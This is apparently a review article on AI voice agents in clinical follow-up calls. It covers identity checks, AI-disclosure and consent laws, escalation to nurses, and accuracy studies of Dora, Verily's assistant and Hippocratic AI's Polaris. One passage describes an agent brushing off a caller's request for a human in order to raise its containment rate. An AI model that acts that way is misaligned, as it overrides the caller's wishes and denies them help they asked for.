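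Reading details back to the caller works well for confirming doses but is dangerous for checking identity. If the agent asks "Is your date of birth March 4, 1955?", anyone can pass by saying yes, and an impostor learns the right answer for the next call. The agent should ask an open question and, if the reply doesn't match, say only that it couldn't confirm the details. Speech recognition will sometimes garble a correct date, so the caller needs a second try, ideally on the keypad, and then a transfer to a member of staff if that fails.

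The clinic also has to decide what information the language model receives before the identity check. If developers put Rosa's whole record in the model's instructions and tell it not to disclose anything until she has verified her identity, the model may still reveal some of the record, either by mistake or because a caller keeps pressing. It is safer for ordinary software to withhold the record until a fixed rule has confirmed the match. Until then, the model has only a name and a phone number, so it can't reveal anything else.

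Rosa also has to check that the agent is genuine, because a fraudster can copy the entire opening, including the AI disclosure, and then ask for her date of birth.

The Turkish speakers whom Moorfields Eye Hospital consulted raised this problem themselves. Sevgi and colleagues met five women and two men, all with limited English, for two hours in May 2025. A community charity, Derman, had recruited them. The meeting was a consultation to guide the design of Dora's Turkish version, not a study of effects, so it can't show that any feature of a call makes patients safer or more trusting. The researchers turned the group's wishes into a ten-point checklist:

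1. Preparation: the patient's healthcare provider announces the call in advance.
2. Verification: the agent proves that the call is genuine, for instance by giving the patient's name and hospital number.
3. Confidentiality: the agent promises that only the clinical team will receive the patient's answers.
4. Clarity and pace: it speaks standard Istanbul Turkish, slowly.
5. Voice: it sounds natural, and patients can choose a male or female voice.
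6. Empathy: its phrasing is warm.
7. Interactivity: patients can ask questions as well as answer them.
8. Dialect handling: it understands regional speech.
9. Accessibility: people with poor sight or limited literacy can use it.
10. Efficiency: it saves patients time on routine matters.

The ten points do not include having the agent say that it is an AI, perhaps because the group already knew this when they discussed what makes a good call. They wanted it to sound human, and one member thought people would answer better if it did. However, a more human voice makes patients less likely to realize on their own that they are talking to software.

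If the agent reads out the hospital number as proof, whoever answers can use it later to get through the hospital's own identity check. The group's other suggestion, a code agreed in advance, avoids this problem as long as the code has no other use. A text message before the call, giving an official number to ring back, would help even patients who have forgotten the code.

### When someone else is on the line

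Verifying Elena's identity doesn't entitle her to hear about her mother Rosa's wound. HIPAA allows a clinic to share relevant information with a relative involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees. Once the agent has verified Rosa's identity, it can ask her whether it may talk to Elena and record whether the permission covers only this call. If Rosa had dementia, staff would need to establish who may speak for her before the agent called, because an agent can't examine a power of attorney over the phone.

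Parents normally speak for small children, but teenagers can have medical information that is private from their parents. California's medical confidentiality law, much of which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reprints, defines a protected group that includes minors who can consent to a service without a parent. Its list of sensitive services includes care for mental health, sexual health and substance use. The law also lets people ask their insurer to use a particular phone number for anything containing medical information. An insurer's voice agent that calls the family home about a 16-year-old's clinic visit could breach the teenager's confidentiality even if the mother who answers passes every identity question.

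Phones also change hands during calls. If Elena hears the opening and then passes the phone to her mother, Rosa, the agent should repeat the essentials. If Elena takes the phone back after Rosa has verified herself, the agent may discuss the operation with the wrong person. Asking "Is this still Rosa?" is a weak check but better than none.

When an interpreter relays the patient's answers, a correct date of birth shows only that someone on the line knows it. The patient may also say less. Several people in the Moorfields group relied on their adult children to translate, and many preferred to discuss health matters without relatives or even official interpreters present. An agent that speaks Turkish could give them this privacy if it also opens the call in Turkish. An English disclosure means little to a patient who doesn't speak English, and one member of the group reported usually hanging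 up on machines that speak English.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

A clinic that tells every caller they are speaking with an AI can still break the law, because disclosure, professional titles and consent each have their own rules.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), usually called AB 3030, has applied since January 2025. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for communications about a patient's health. In an audio call, they must give a spoken disclaimer at the start and end, along with clear instructions for reaching a person. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed these duties as existing law in August 2026. AB 3030 does not name insurers among the organisations it covers.

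The law has two exceptions that matter for voice agents. It doesn't apply to administrative matters such as appointments and bills, or to a communication that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Suppose AI drafts a message about Rosa's blood test. If a nurse reads and reviews the draft and the agent speaks it unchanged, the clinic doesn't have to add the disclaimer. But if Rosa asks what the result means, the agent composes a new answer that no nurse has read, so the exception doesn't cover it.

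The administrative exception is just as easy to lose. A call about moving an appointment is exempt until the caller mentions a problem with her chest, and by then it is too late to give the disclaimer at the start of the call. A clinic can't know which callers will raise a medical problem, so the practical solution is to give the disclaimer on every call. The closing disclaimer is harder to guarantee, since many people hang up before hearing it. AB 3030 also doesn't define when a call ends if it is transferred to a nurse, so the agent should give the closing disclaimer before the transfer.

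The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 differ from California's law and from one another.

| Law | Who has the duty | When they must disclose | A call only about a booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | At the start and end of the call | Exempt |
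| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers, and licensed professionals | When someone clearly asks; professionals must also do so at the start of high-risk interactions | Usually only if the caller asks |
| Texas | The provider of the care | By the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Unclear |
| EU, Article 50 | The company that provides the AI system | By the first interaction | Covered, unless the AI is obvious |

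Utah counts the collection of health data as high-risk, so a question about Rosa's hip is probably enough to require disclosure at the start of the call. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2025, it extended its AI law to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

The wording of the Texas law seems to let a hospital disclose its AI in first-visit paperwork, months before an agent calls. The law firm Reed Smith calls the language clunky and expects the authorities to require disclosure before or during the interaction itself. Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* describes a second Texas law, which requires physicians to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

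Article 50 of the AI Act applies from August 2, 2026, and makes no exception for administrative calls. It also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. This could apply to an agent that analyses a patient's voice for frustration, even if the patient already knows the agent is an AI.

### Not claiming to be a nurse

It would be unlawful in California for an AI agent to say "I'm Amy, your nurse", even if it had just said that it was an AI. California already had laws barring unlicensed people from using medical titles, but they explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended them to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles. It also prohibits wording that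 implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use is a separate violation.

"AI nurse" is a harder case because "AI" makes it clear that no human is speaking, but "nurse" is still a protected title. A cautious clinic would avoid the phrase. Munjal Shah, Hippocratic AI's chief executive, refuses to describe his company's agent as a nurse, according to the notes for his interview with NEJM AI.

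Another California law, AB 1979, bars clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence, even if the AI is honestly labelled. Clinics may still use AI for reminders and similar messages. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and most California bills take effect the following January, according to GovBuddy.

### Consent to the call and to the recording

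Consent to an automated call matters only when the clinic rings the patient. US law prohibits using an artificial or prerecorded voice in calls to mobile phones unless the call is for an emergency or the person has expressly consented beforehand, according to the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2020). The FCC, the federal regulator for telephone calls, confirmed in 2024 that the rule covers AI-generated voices, as Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reports. The message must also identify the organisation responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*.

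Some health calls to mobiles are exempt from the consent rule. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims lists reminders, laboratory results, prescription notices and follow-up after discharge to prevent readmission. Billing calls don't qualify, according to Epstein Becker Green. The exemption's conditions, described in JD Supra's *A Band-Aid Remedy*, suit a recorded reminder better than a conversation. The call must be free to the patient, offer an opt-out and last less than a minute, and a provider can make only one a day and three a week. Rosa's opening alone would use 17 of the 60 seconds. Health calls to home lines have a separate exemption, limited to three a week, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021).

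A clinic that wants to hold full conversations with patients should therefore get their consent. The FCC has accepted that a patient who gives a clinic her phone number consents to health calls related to her care, but a clear consent statement on the admission form is harder to dispute.

Patients can withdraw their consent, but an FCC order effective November 25, 2026 lets a hospital treat an opt-out from payment reminders as applying only to those reminders, so the patient still gets calls about her recovery. The Legal 500's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules For Informational Calls, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026) adds that callers may now name one exclusive way to opt out, if they disclose it clearly. A patient who tells a voice agent "please stop calling me" will reasonably think she has opted out, so the hospital should honour the request even if it has chosen another method.

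The FCC has also proposed requiring callers to disclose during the call that they are using AI. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the source of the voice makes no difference to someone who gets a simple appointment message, and argued for special rules for interactive AI. This seems right, since a recorded reminder doesn't interpret speech and so can't misinterpret what Rosa says.

Recording a call needs separate consent. US federal law allows recording if one party to the call agrees, but California and several other states require everyone's agreement to record a confidential call. If Elena joins her mother on the line, she needs to hear the notice too. Anyone who objects should be able to speak to staff without being recorded.

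### Does disclosure change what callers do?

The best-known experiment with disclosure on the telephone comes from sales. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a software agent or a human. The software sold as much as proficient salespeople when it didn't reveal what it was, but disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80% and made calls much shorter. Customers who knew it was software thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

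The effect on patients is probably smaller, because Rosa has a reason to talk to the clinic that operated on her, while people readily end sales calls. But curt answers would also be a problem in healthcare, because a patient in a hurry may not mention the swelling in her leg. Late disclosure did less harm in the experiment, but AB 3030 requires the disclaimer at the start of calls about a patient's health.

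People may also be more candid with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had a virtual human on a screen interview people. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. This agrees with the older keypad studies of drinking and drug use. Telling callers that they are speaking to an AI could therefore lose some of them and get franker answers from those who stay. Neither experiment involved patients on the phone with a modern language model, so we can only guess how large either effect would be in a follow-up call.

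The Moorfields group heard the recorded call once before the moderator revealed that the speaker was an AI. The researchers didn't measure trust before and after the reveal, so we can't tell whether it changed. The group accepted the agent only for routine, informational tasks.

A hospital could run a better test on its own calls while still telling every patient that the caller is an AI. It could randomly vary the wording of the disclosure, or text a random half of its patients in advance, and compare hang-ups, reported symptoms and requests for staff. To detect a rise in hang-ups from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 calls in each group on the usual statistical assumptions. A large health system could make that many calls within weeks.

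### Whom does disclosure protect?

A sceptic could say that all this protects the clinic more than Rosa. If her alternative is a 40-minute queue or a line that nobody answers at night, she will talk to the AI whether she likes it or not, and the clinic can later point out that it told her. The laws partly support this objection. Utah protects an organisation from enforcement over its disclosure duties if its agent discloses that it is an AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. Texas allows disclosure through a web link. AB 3030 requires instructions for reaching a person but sets no limit on how long that person may take to answer.

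Utah's safe harbour covers only the disclosure duties. Under the same chapter of the code, an organisation that breaches consumer protection law can't blame its generative AI as a defence.

Knowing that she is talking to software also helps Rosa decide what to say. She would expect a nurse to notice that she was short of breath or close to tears, but she can tell the software these things, spell the name of a drug, challenge an answer that sounds wrong or ask for staff. However, "I'm an AI assistant" helps her do this only if she already knows what such software tends to miss. A clinic could add one sentence: "I may mishear you or miss how you sound, so please correct me and tell me if you feel unwell."

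Rosa's option to ask for staff is only real if someone answers. A clinic can check this by counting how many callers ask for a person and how many reach one, and by measuring how long they wait. If most callers who ask for a person give up in the queue, the sceptic is right about that clinic.

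## When does the agent hand a call to a person, and how often does it miss the need?

A voice agent can fail to transfer a patient who needs a nurse, and the patient may be harmed. It can also transfer so many patients who don't need a nurse that the nurses fall behind and urgent callers have to wait. A more cautious agent misses fewer patients who need a nurse but transfers more who don't, so a clinic has to know both error rates before it can judge either.

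### Triggers and routes

To get a caller to a person, an agent can tell the caller to ring 911 or 999 at once, bring a staff member onto the line, or arrange a callback within a set time. The table matches these three routes to eight common triggers. Several of the examples come from Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, which lists what the company tests its agent on. The routes are reasonable defaults, not an official standard, so a clinic's doctors and nurses should approve them.

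| Trigger | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent symptom | "I can't catch my breath and I'm wheezing" | Emergency instructions, and a nurse joins the line if one is free |
| Self-harm | "I don't want to be here anymore" | Live transfer, with a crisis line number; emergency instructions if the caller has already taken something |
| Abnormal reading | A blood sodium of 122, when the normal range starts at 135 | Live transfer, once the caller has confirmed the number |
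| Drug reaction or overdose | Twice the single-dose limit of an allergy drug | Live transfer; emergency instructions for swelling of the face or trouble breathing |
| Uncertainty | "It's my chest, or maybe more my back" | One clarifying question, then live transfer if the cause could be urgent |
| Failed understanding | The software can't interpret two answers in a row | Live transfer, or a callback the same day |
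| Distress | The caller is crying or very confused | Live transfer |
| Caller's request | "I'd like to talk to a human please" | Live transfer or callback, whichever the caller prefers |

The same trigger can be urgent in one call and not in another, so the agent may have to ask a question or two before it chooses a route. A rash from a new antibiotic, for example, can often wait for a callback that afternoon, but not if the patient's lips are swollen. Hippocratic AI says that Polaris asks such questions whenever a patient mentions symptoms or seems distressed, and then either continues or transfers the call to a nurse. In the company's scheme, breathlessness with chest pain means an immediate transfer, while mild knee pain after exercise leads only to a note for the next visit. The questions should stop as soon as one answer determines the route, so a patient with chest pain who is short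 of breath shouldn't also have to rate the pain from one to ten.

Callers may hint at suicide without naming it. Hippocratic AI wants its agent to express concern, ask what the caller means, give the 988 crisis line number and alert a person immediately, without attempting therapy. The agent should still transfer the call after giving the number, because someone in that state may not make a second call.

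A request for a human is the easiest trigger to recognise, but a clinic may be tempted to weaken it because every transfer lowers the agent's containment rate, the share of calls it handles without a person. Managers may have promised a certain rate when they bought the system. When a caller asks for a person and the agent answers "I can help you with that", it improves the rate by not doing what the caller asked.

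Hippocratic AI reports that Polaris 5.0 detects escalations correctly 99.75% of the time. The test used 3,400 call transcripts, each labelled by three nurses, so the agent got about eight or nine wrong. The company doesn't say how many of these errors were missed escalations and how many were false alarms. If 340 of the transcripts called for escalation, the agent missed between 0% of those patients (if every error was a false alarm) and 2.5% (if every error was a miss). The test also starts from text, so it doesn't count escalations the agent would miss because speech recognition lost a symptom.

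### What has to reach the nurse

Ruth, the 67-year-old whose chest has felt tight since last night, has already explained herself once. If the nurse opens with "How can I help?", Ruth may give a shorter version and leave out her chest. The nurse therefore needs a note on the screen before saying hello, such as this one:

> Ruth is 67, and her date of birth is confirmed. She is at home alone, and her callback number is her mobile. She said, "My chest's been tight since last night." She has not been asked about breathlessness or pain in the arm or jaw. She has been told that a nurse is joining. Friday's appointment is unchanged.

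Ruth's own words belong in the note because a summary might turn "tight" into "discomfort". It is just as important to list the questions the agent didn't ask, because otherwise a nurse who sees no mention of breathlessness may assume Ruth denied it. The nurse also needs to know what the agent has already told Ruth, in case some of it was wrong.

If Ruth needs an ambulance, the agent should get her address early, while she can still speak, because a call centre that dials 911 itself may reach the dispatcher for its own area instead of hers.

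### When nobody answers

In a cold transfer, the agent connects the caller to another number and leaves the call. In a warm transfer, it stays on the line until a person has taken over. According to Hippocratic AI, Polaris has supported both since version 3.0 and passes the context of the call to the person who takes over. A cold transfer is fine for a question about parking but dangerous for an urgent symptom, because the log records "transferred" even if the caller is listening to hold music or a voicemail greeting.

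An urgent transfer should count as complete only when a staff member accepts it. If nobody accepts within, say, 30 seconds, the agent should try a second number. If that fails, it should tell the caller plainly that no nurse is available and that they need to call 911 now. It shouldn't promise that someone will be with them shortly unless it has confirmed this. At night the agent may have to skip the transfer altogether, and the clinic should write that rule before the first night call.

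Failed callbacks are harder to notice. No one is specifically responsible for a request in a shared inbox, and the patient may wait for hours believing a nurse has seen it. Each callback needs a named person or team, a deadline, and an alarm to someone else if the deadline is missed. The patient should also hear the deadline and what to do if the symptom gets worse before then. If the patient doesn't answer when the nurse calls, a clinician has to decide whether to keep trying, call a relative or send someone to the house.

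### How Dora reaches a decision

Dora has the most complete published record of any agent that decides whether to hand a patient over to a person. It calls patients three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery and asks each one about the same five symptoms. Two of them, new flashing lights and new floaters (specks that drift across the field of view), can be signs that the retina is coming away from the back of the eye, which can cause blindness.

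Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, describe how the Dutch version of Dora handles answers. A machine-learning program called a classifier matches each answer to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye" or "poor vision", and gives a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. The software then rates each symptom as absent, present but not significant, significant, or unclear. It recommends that a clinician review the patient if any symptom is significant or unclear, or if the patient asks a question that Dora can't answer.

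The last step is deterministic, but its result depends on the classifier reading each answer correctly. If a patient says "yes" to floaters and that answer isn't recorded, the fixed rule will work as designed and still clear the patient.

Sevgi and colleagues report that Ufonia's staff will also review the quality and safety of calls in the planned Moorfields trial, where a language model will replace only the scripted conversation. The accuracy figures below come from the scripted versions and may not hold in the trial, because a different conversation will feed different answers into the rule.

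### The UK study

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) tested Dora on patients of Imperial College Healthcare in London and Oxford University Hospitals. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live and could take over if necessary. The ophthalmologist also decided, without seeing Dora's conclusions, whether the patient could be discharged or needed further review. *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (de Pennington, Mole and colleagues, 2021) published the study plan before recruitment began, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

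Of 767 suitable patients, 225 agreed to take part, and 195 calls produced a decision from both Dora and the ophthalmologist.

| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |

The agent flagged 60 of the 64 patients who needed attention, a sensitivity of 94%. It correctly left 113 of the other 131 unflagged, a specificity of 86%. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%. A clinician called the four missed patients and found that none of them needed a review after all.

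Most disagreements came from misunderstood or badly transcribed answers, especially mixed ones such as "no, yes". The question about vision performed worst, identifying only 8 of the 12 patients who had a problem. Meinert and colleagues think this was because it asked for a yes or no, which is hard to give when a patient's sight is better in one way and worse in another. Ufonia has since changed how Dora handles the question.

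The 94% measures how well Dora agrees with one ophthalmologist who heard the same call. It doesn't measure how many eye problems Dora finds, because both would miss a problem that never came up in the call. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 later had an unexpected change in treatment, and the ophthalmologist had also wanted to discharge all 11. Ten of these changes came from planned examinations, mostly of patients who had a trace of inflammation and no symptoms. Seven of the ten were among the 37 patients at Imperial, all of whom had an examination, and three were among the 80 at Oxford, where about half did. The difference in examination rates probably explains part of that gap.

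The study also provides no direct evidence that Dora would catch the complications that matter most, because no patient had a detached retina or endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye. The patients were easier than average for a voice agent, since the researchers excluded people with poor hearing, cognitive difficulties or limited English. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, though public research money paid for the study.

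Nearly all of the 20 participants interviewed were willing to use Dora again, but about half had doubts about using it for patients with complications. Several wanted a two-step process in which anyone with a concern could speak to a person. One participant, who has autism, found the whole call extremely distressing because there was no chance to ask relevant questions. Distress is a good reason to hand over a call, but it isn't among the five symptoms Dora assesses.

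Hospitals have used Dora without waiting for a larger study. Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians' time*, which cites the BBC, reports that nine UK hospital trusts have used it and that it made more than 12,000 calls in a year. Analyzing those patients' outcomes could reveal far more about rare complications than data from the original 202 patients.

### The Dutch study

Wanten and colleagues tested a Dutch version of Dora at the university eye clinic in Maastricht. It translated patients' answers into English for the existing classifier and translated Dora's replies back into Dutch. Dora called patients one week and four weeks after surgery. As part of their normal care, most patients also had a telephone consultation with a clinician in the first week, and all had a hospital examination in the fourth. The study can therefore compare Dora's calls with both clinicians' calls and hospital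 examinations.

At one week, the clinicians had concerns about one of 87 patients, and Dora flagged that patient, so its sensitivity against the telephone consultation was 100%. That is higher than the British result, but with only one case, the true sensitivity could be as low as 21%. Dora also flagged 50 of the other 86 patients, a specificity of 42%, so a nurse would have had to call 51 people to find the one with a problem.

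A clinician who listened to recordings of Dora's calls without knowing Dora's conclusions wanted a review for 44 of 100 patients, judging by the published percentages. The clinicians who phoned patients themselves had concerns about only one in 87. The patients were largely the same, so the conversation probably made the difference, which would explain part of why Dora raises so many false alarms. A clinician who hears that an eye is a bit red can ask how red and since when, and may be satisfied with the answer. Dora's script moves on to the next symptom, so whoever reviews the recording has to be cautious. This is a good argument for letting a language model hold the conversation, provided that its extra questions don't also lead it to dismiss real warning signs.

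Repeating a question can also cause an agent to miss a symptom. Two patients told Dora in the first week that they had new floaters, but the software didn't recognize their answers. When it repeated the question, both said no, and it recorded no floaters. Neither error led Dora to clear a patient whom the reviewing clinician wanted to see. Still, an agent that only partly recognizes a reported symptom should flag that answer for a person to check, even if the patient says no the second time.

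Examinations at four weeks found that four of 98 patients needed an unexpected change in treatment, which neither Dora's call nor the clinician who reviewed the recordings had picked up. Three had no symptoms, but a doctor saw inflammatory cells in their eyes through a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye. One of the three also had a leftover fragment of lens. The fourth patient reported double vision at the visit, which came from the eye that hadn't had the operation.

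Questions can't find a problem that the patient doesn't feel, whether a person or a program asks them. It is less certain how much these misses matter. Wanten and colleagues cite trials in which patients given a placebo for inflammation developed retinal swelling about as often as patients given steroids, so some of the treatment may have been unnecessary. A lens fragment is more serious because it can lead to chronic inflammation or glaucoma. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace routine telephone consultations but not the final examination.

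One positive patient is too few to support the first half of that conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review by Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. It finds the British evidence good enough for selected telephone pathways in populations where the agent has been validated, and states that safety depends on escalation routes and human oversight as well as on the software.

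### Ten thousand calls

Percentages hide how much work an agent creates, so it helps to turn them into patients. Take a hospital that makes 10,000 follow-up calls, and assume that 10% of the patients, or 1,000, need a review. With Dora's British accuracy,

- found: 1,000 × 0.94 = 940
- missed: 1,000 − 940 = 60
- false alarms: 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260.

Nurses would have 2,200 people to call back, of whom 43% would have a real problem. At ten minutes per call, the figure Meinert and colleagues used in their cost estimate, this would take about 367 hours. Calling all 10,000 patients would take 1,667 hours, so the agent would save 1,300 hours of nursing time but miss 60 patients with a real problem. Given the uncertainty in the British study, the number missed could be anywhere from about 17 to 152.

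If 60 misses are too many, the hospital can reduce them by flagging patients on weaker evidence, but it will get more false alarms. The table compares Dora with two invented settings, one more cautious and one less.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 85% | 95% | 150 | 450 | 217 |
| Dora, UK study | 94% | 86% | 60 | 1,260 | 367 |
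| More cautious | 98% | 70% | 20 | 2,700 | 613 |

Going from the least cautious setting to Dora's finds 90 more patients and takes 150 more hours of nursing, or less than two hours per patient. The next step up in caution finds only 40 more and takes another 247 hours, or over six hours per patient. Six hours would be a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a detached retina, but a lot for mild inflammation that clears up on its own. A hospital should therefore set the level of caution separately for each symptom. It can send every report of new flashes to a person, however vague, but require clearer evidence before sending a report of slight redness.

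False alarms can also cause misses. If the hospital has 400 nurse hours and the agent creates 613 hours of callbacks, some of the extra patients it finds will wait behind people who are well. Nurses may also pay less attention when most of their calls are false alarms.

The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how many patients need help. In the British study, the ophthalmologist wanted a review for a third of the patients, and 77% of Dora's flags were right. If only 100 of 10,000 patients needed a review, an agent with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 94 of them and raise 1,386 false alarms, so about 6% of its flags would be right. A clinic therefore can't expect a vendor's figure for correct flags in one group of patients to hold in another. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between groups, though they also change when the patients are sicker, harder to hear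 or less sure of their symptoms.

Some of the 60 missed patients would still get help. Dora tells patients to seek care if symptoms appear or get worse, and people with a painful eye may well do that without being told. But patients who hear that everything sounds fine may wait longer, and neither study measured this.

### Verily's test on invented patients

Eye surgeons know roughly what can go wrong after a cataract operation, but an agent that takes any symptom from any caller has a much harder job. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports a test of such a system, the Personal Health Assistant from Verily, a health technology company, on 772 synthetic cases. The assistant is a mobile app, so the test didn't include telephone audio. It ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

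Verily built the cases from a published book of telephone triage protocols for nurses. In each case, a program played the patient and revealed details only when the assistant asked for them. The assistant could tell the patient to seek care immediately, arrange a non-urgent appointment or look after themselves at home. Five physicians were assigned to judge each case without seeing the assistant's answer. Their most common verdict counted as correct, with ties going to the more urgent level.

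The company had set its limits in advance. A result passed only if its whole 95% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, was below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case rated too low | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | 15% | Failed |
| Case rated too high | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | 30% | Passed |

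The assistant failed both tests of under-triage. It was far below the limit on over-triage, so Verily could make it more cautious and still pass that test, but it isn't clear whether this would be enough to pass the other two. To meet the urgent criterion with 406 cases, the assistant could have made no more than about 11 errors, and it made 28.

Most of the 28 were difficult cases on which the physicians disagreed. The assistant underrated 25 of the 94 disputed cases, more than a quarter, but only 3 of the 312 that all the physicians agreed were urgent. A caller with an ambiguous symptom should get a person, but 27 of the 28 patients would have been told to book an ordinary appointment.

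Results with real callers could be better or worse. Invented patients tend to describe their illnesses more typically than real ones do. The assistant also received an unusually full medical history for every patient, including a summary of a recent visit, which a healthy 25-year-old might not have. Everyone who ran the study worked for Verily and held shares in it, and they deserve credit for publishing a failure.

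### Fewer escalations at Polaris

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that Hippocratic AI's Polaris escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% in August, after an upgrade from version 3 to version 4. These figures include immediate transfers and cases for staff to review within 24 hours. Immediate transfers alone fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. The company attributes the drop to specialist models that ask better follow-up questions and so avoid unnecessary escalations.

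That explanation is plausible. In Maastricht, clinicians who could ask follow-up questions worried about far fewer patients than the clinician who only heard Dora's recordings. The change spares staff 2,630 escalations per 100,000 calls, and nurses with fewer false alarms can respond to real ones sooner.

But an agent that had become worse at noticing symptoms would also escalate fewer calls. The escalation rate counts correct escalations and false alarms together and leaves out missed patients. If 500 of 100,000 callers needed a person, Polaris could have found them all in August with its 770 escalations, and the upgrade may have removed only false alarms. If 1,500 needed one, at least 730 were missed. The same doubt applies to the pilot on Duke's triage line.

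The fall in the escalation rate can't be called an improvement without knowing whether the calls were similar in both months. A new client with 50,000 appointment reminders would lower the rate without any change in the software. Clinicians would also have to review calls that the agent did not escalate and count how many patients it should have passed to a person. It would help to know what happened to the patients in those calls over the next few days, because a reviewer can only judge what was said.

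Hippocratic AI reports that the error rate of its escalation specialist fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, and it classes all the remaining errors as harmless. This is some evidence that the agent didn't simply stop noticing symptoms. But if the rate counts all connected calls, 0.07% means 70 errors per 100,000 calls, against 770 escalations. In the worst case, where all 70 errors were missed escalations and all 770 escalations were correct, Polaris would have missed 8% of the callers who needed a person. Dora missed 6% of the patients whom the ophthalmologist wanted to review.

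### Would a nurse miss fewer?

Telephone nurses also miss urgent cases, but there is no agreed limit on how many urgent callers a telephone service for adults may rate as less urgent than they are. Verily therefore had trouble choosing a limit, and the 5% it chose is based partly on guidance for trauma care.

Direct comparisons are scarce. In the week-one calls in Maastricht, Dora and a clinician spoke to the same patients by telephone, but only one patient in 87 gave cause for concern, which is too few to show which of the two misses more. The patient who later reported double vision had not mentioned it to either of them. At that rate, a study would need about 4,350 patients to include 50 with a problem.

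In its paper, Hippocratic AI reports 99.90% correct advice for Polaris 4 and 81.16% for human clinicians on equivalent tasks, as judged by American physicians and nurses. But the Polaris figure covers all connected calls, and the clinicians can't have answered those same calls. If many of the Polaris calls were simple reminders, the agent had fewer chances to be wrong. Neither group made any errors that the judges rated as severe.

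A fair trial would randomly assign incoming calls to the agent or to nurses, have clinicians judge both sets without knowing who had handled each call, and check a week later which callers had ended up in hospital. It should also count the callers who gave up before they reached anyone. Even a nurse who judges every call correctly can't help a patient who hangs up after 40 minutes on hold. If the agent answers at once, the benefit of reaching those patients could outweigh a somewhat higher rate of missed symptoms.

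## Why are clinical judgement and medication changes kept under clinician review?

Some calls lead to a decision about a drug, and hospitals usually want a clinician to make or approve that decision. How much the approval matters depends on the decision. For example, Daniel, the patient whose "fifteen units" of insulin a voice agent might hear as "fifty", may need five kinds of help with his medicines over a year.

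| Act | Example | Judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | "It's time for your evening insulin" | Almost none, if the schedule is current |
| Taking a refill request | The agent writes down the drug, the dose and the pharmacy | Noticing that Daniel has already run out or has mentioned a symptom |
| Renewing an unchanged prescription | Another 90 days of the same tablets | Deciding that the drug is still safe and still needed |
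| Adjusting a dose within an approved protocol | 16 units become 18 | Following the rule, and recognising a patient it doesn't fit |
| Choosing or stopping a drug | Daniel changes from insulin to something else | Making a diagnosis, comparing treatments and finding out what Daniel wants |

Voice agents already give reminders and take refill requests, while clinicians still decide which drugs to use and which to stop. Most of the disagreement is about the two tasks that fall between these.

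Some dose changes may be safer to automate than some prescription renewals, even though a renewal keeps the patient on the same drug. The patient's health may have changed. If Daniel's kidneys have got much worse since his last visit, the metformin that suited him a year ago could now harm him. By contrast, if a clinician has already written instructions for adjusting his insulin, software that follows them makes no new medical decision, and his glucose meter shows the result the next morning.

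### What a reviewer is supposed to catch

The reasons for clinician review have been discussed publicly in Utah, where a chatbot from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals under an agreement with the state since about the start of 2026. The state's medical board has objected.

The chatbot checks Surescripts, which records the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what Surescripts leaves out compared with a full medical record, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. A hospital doctor may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

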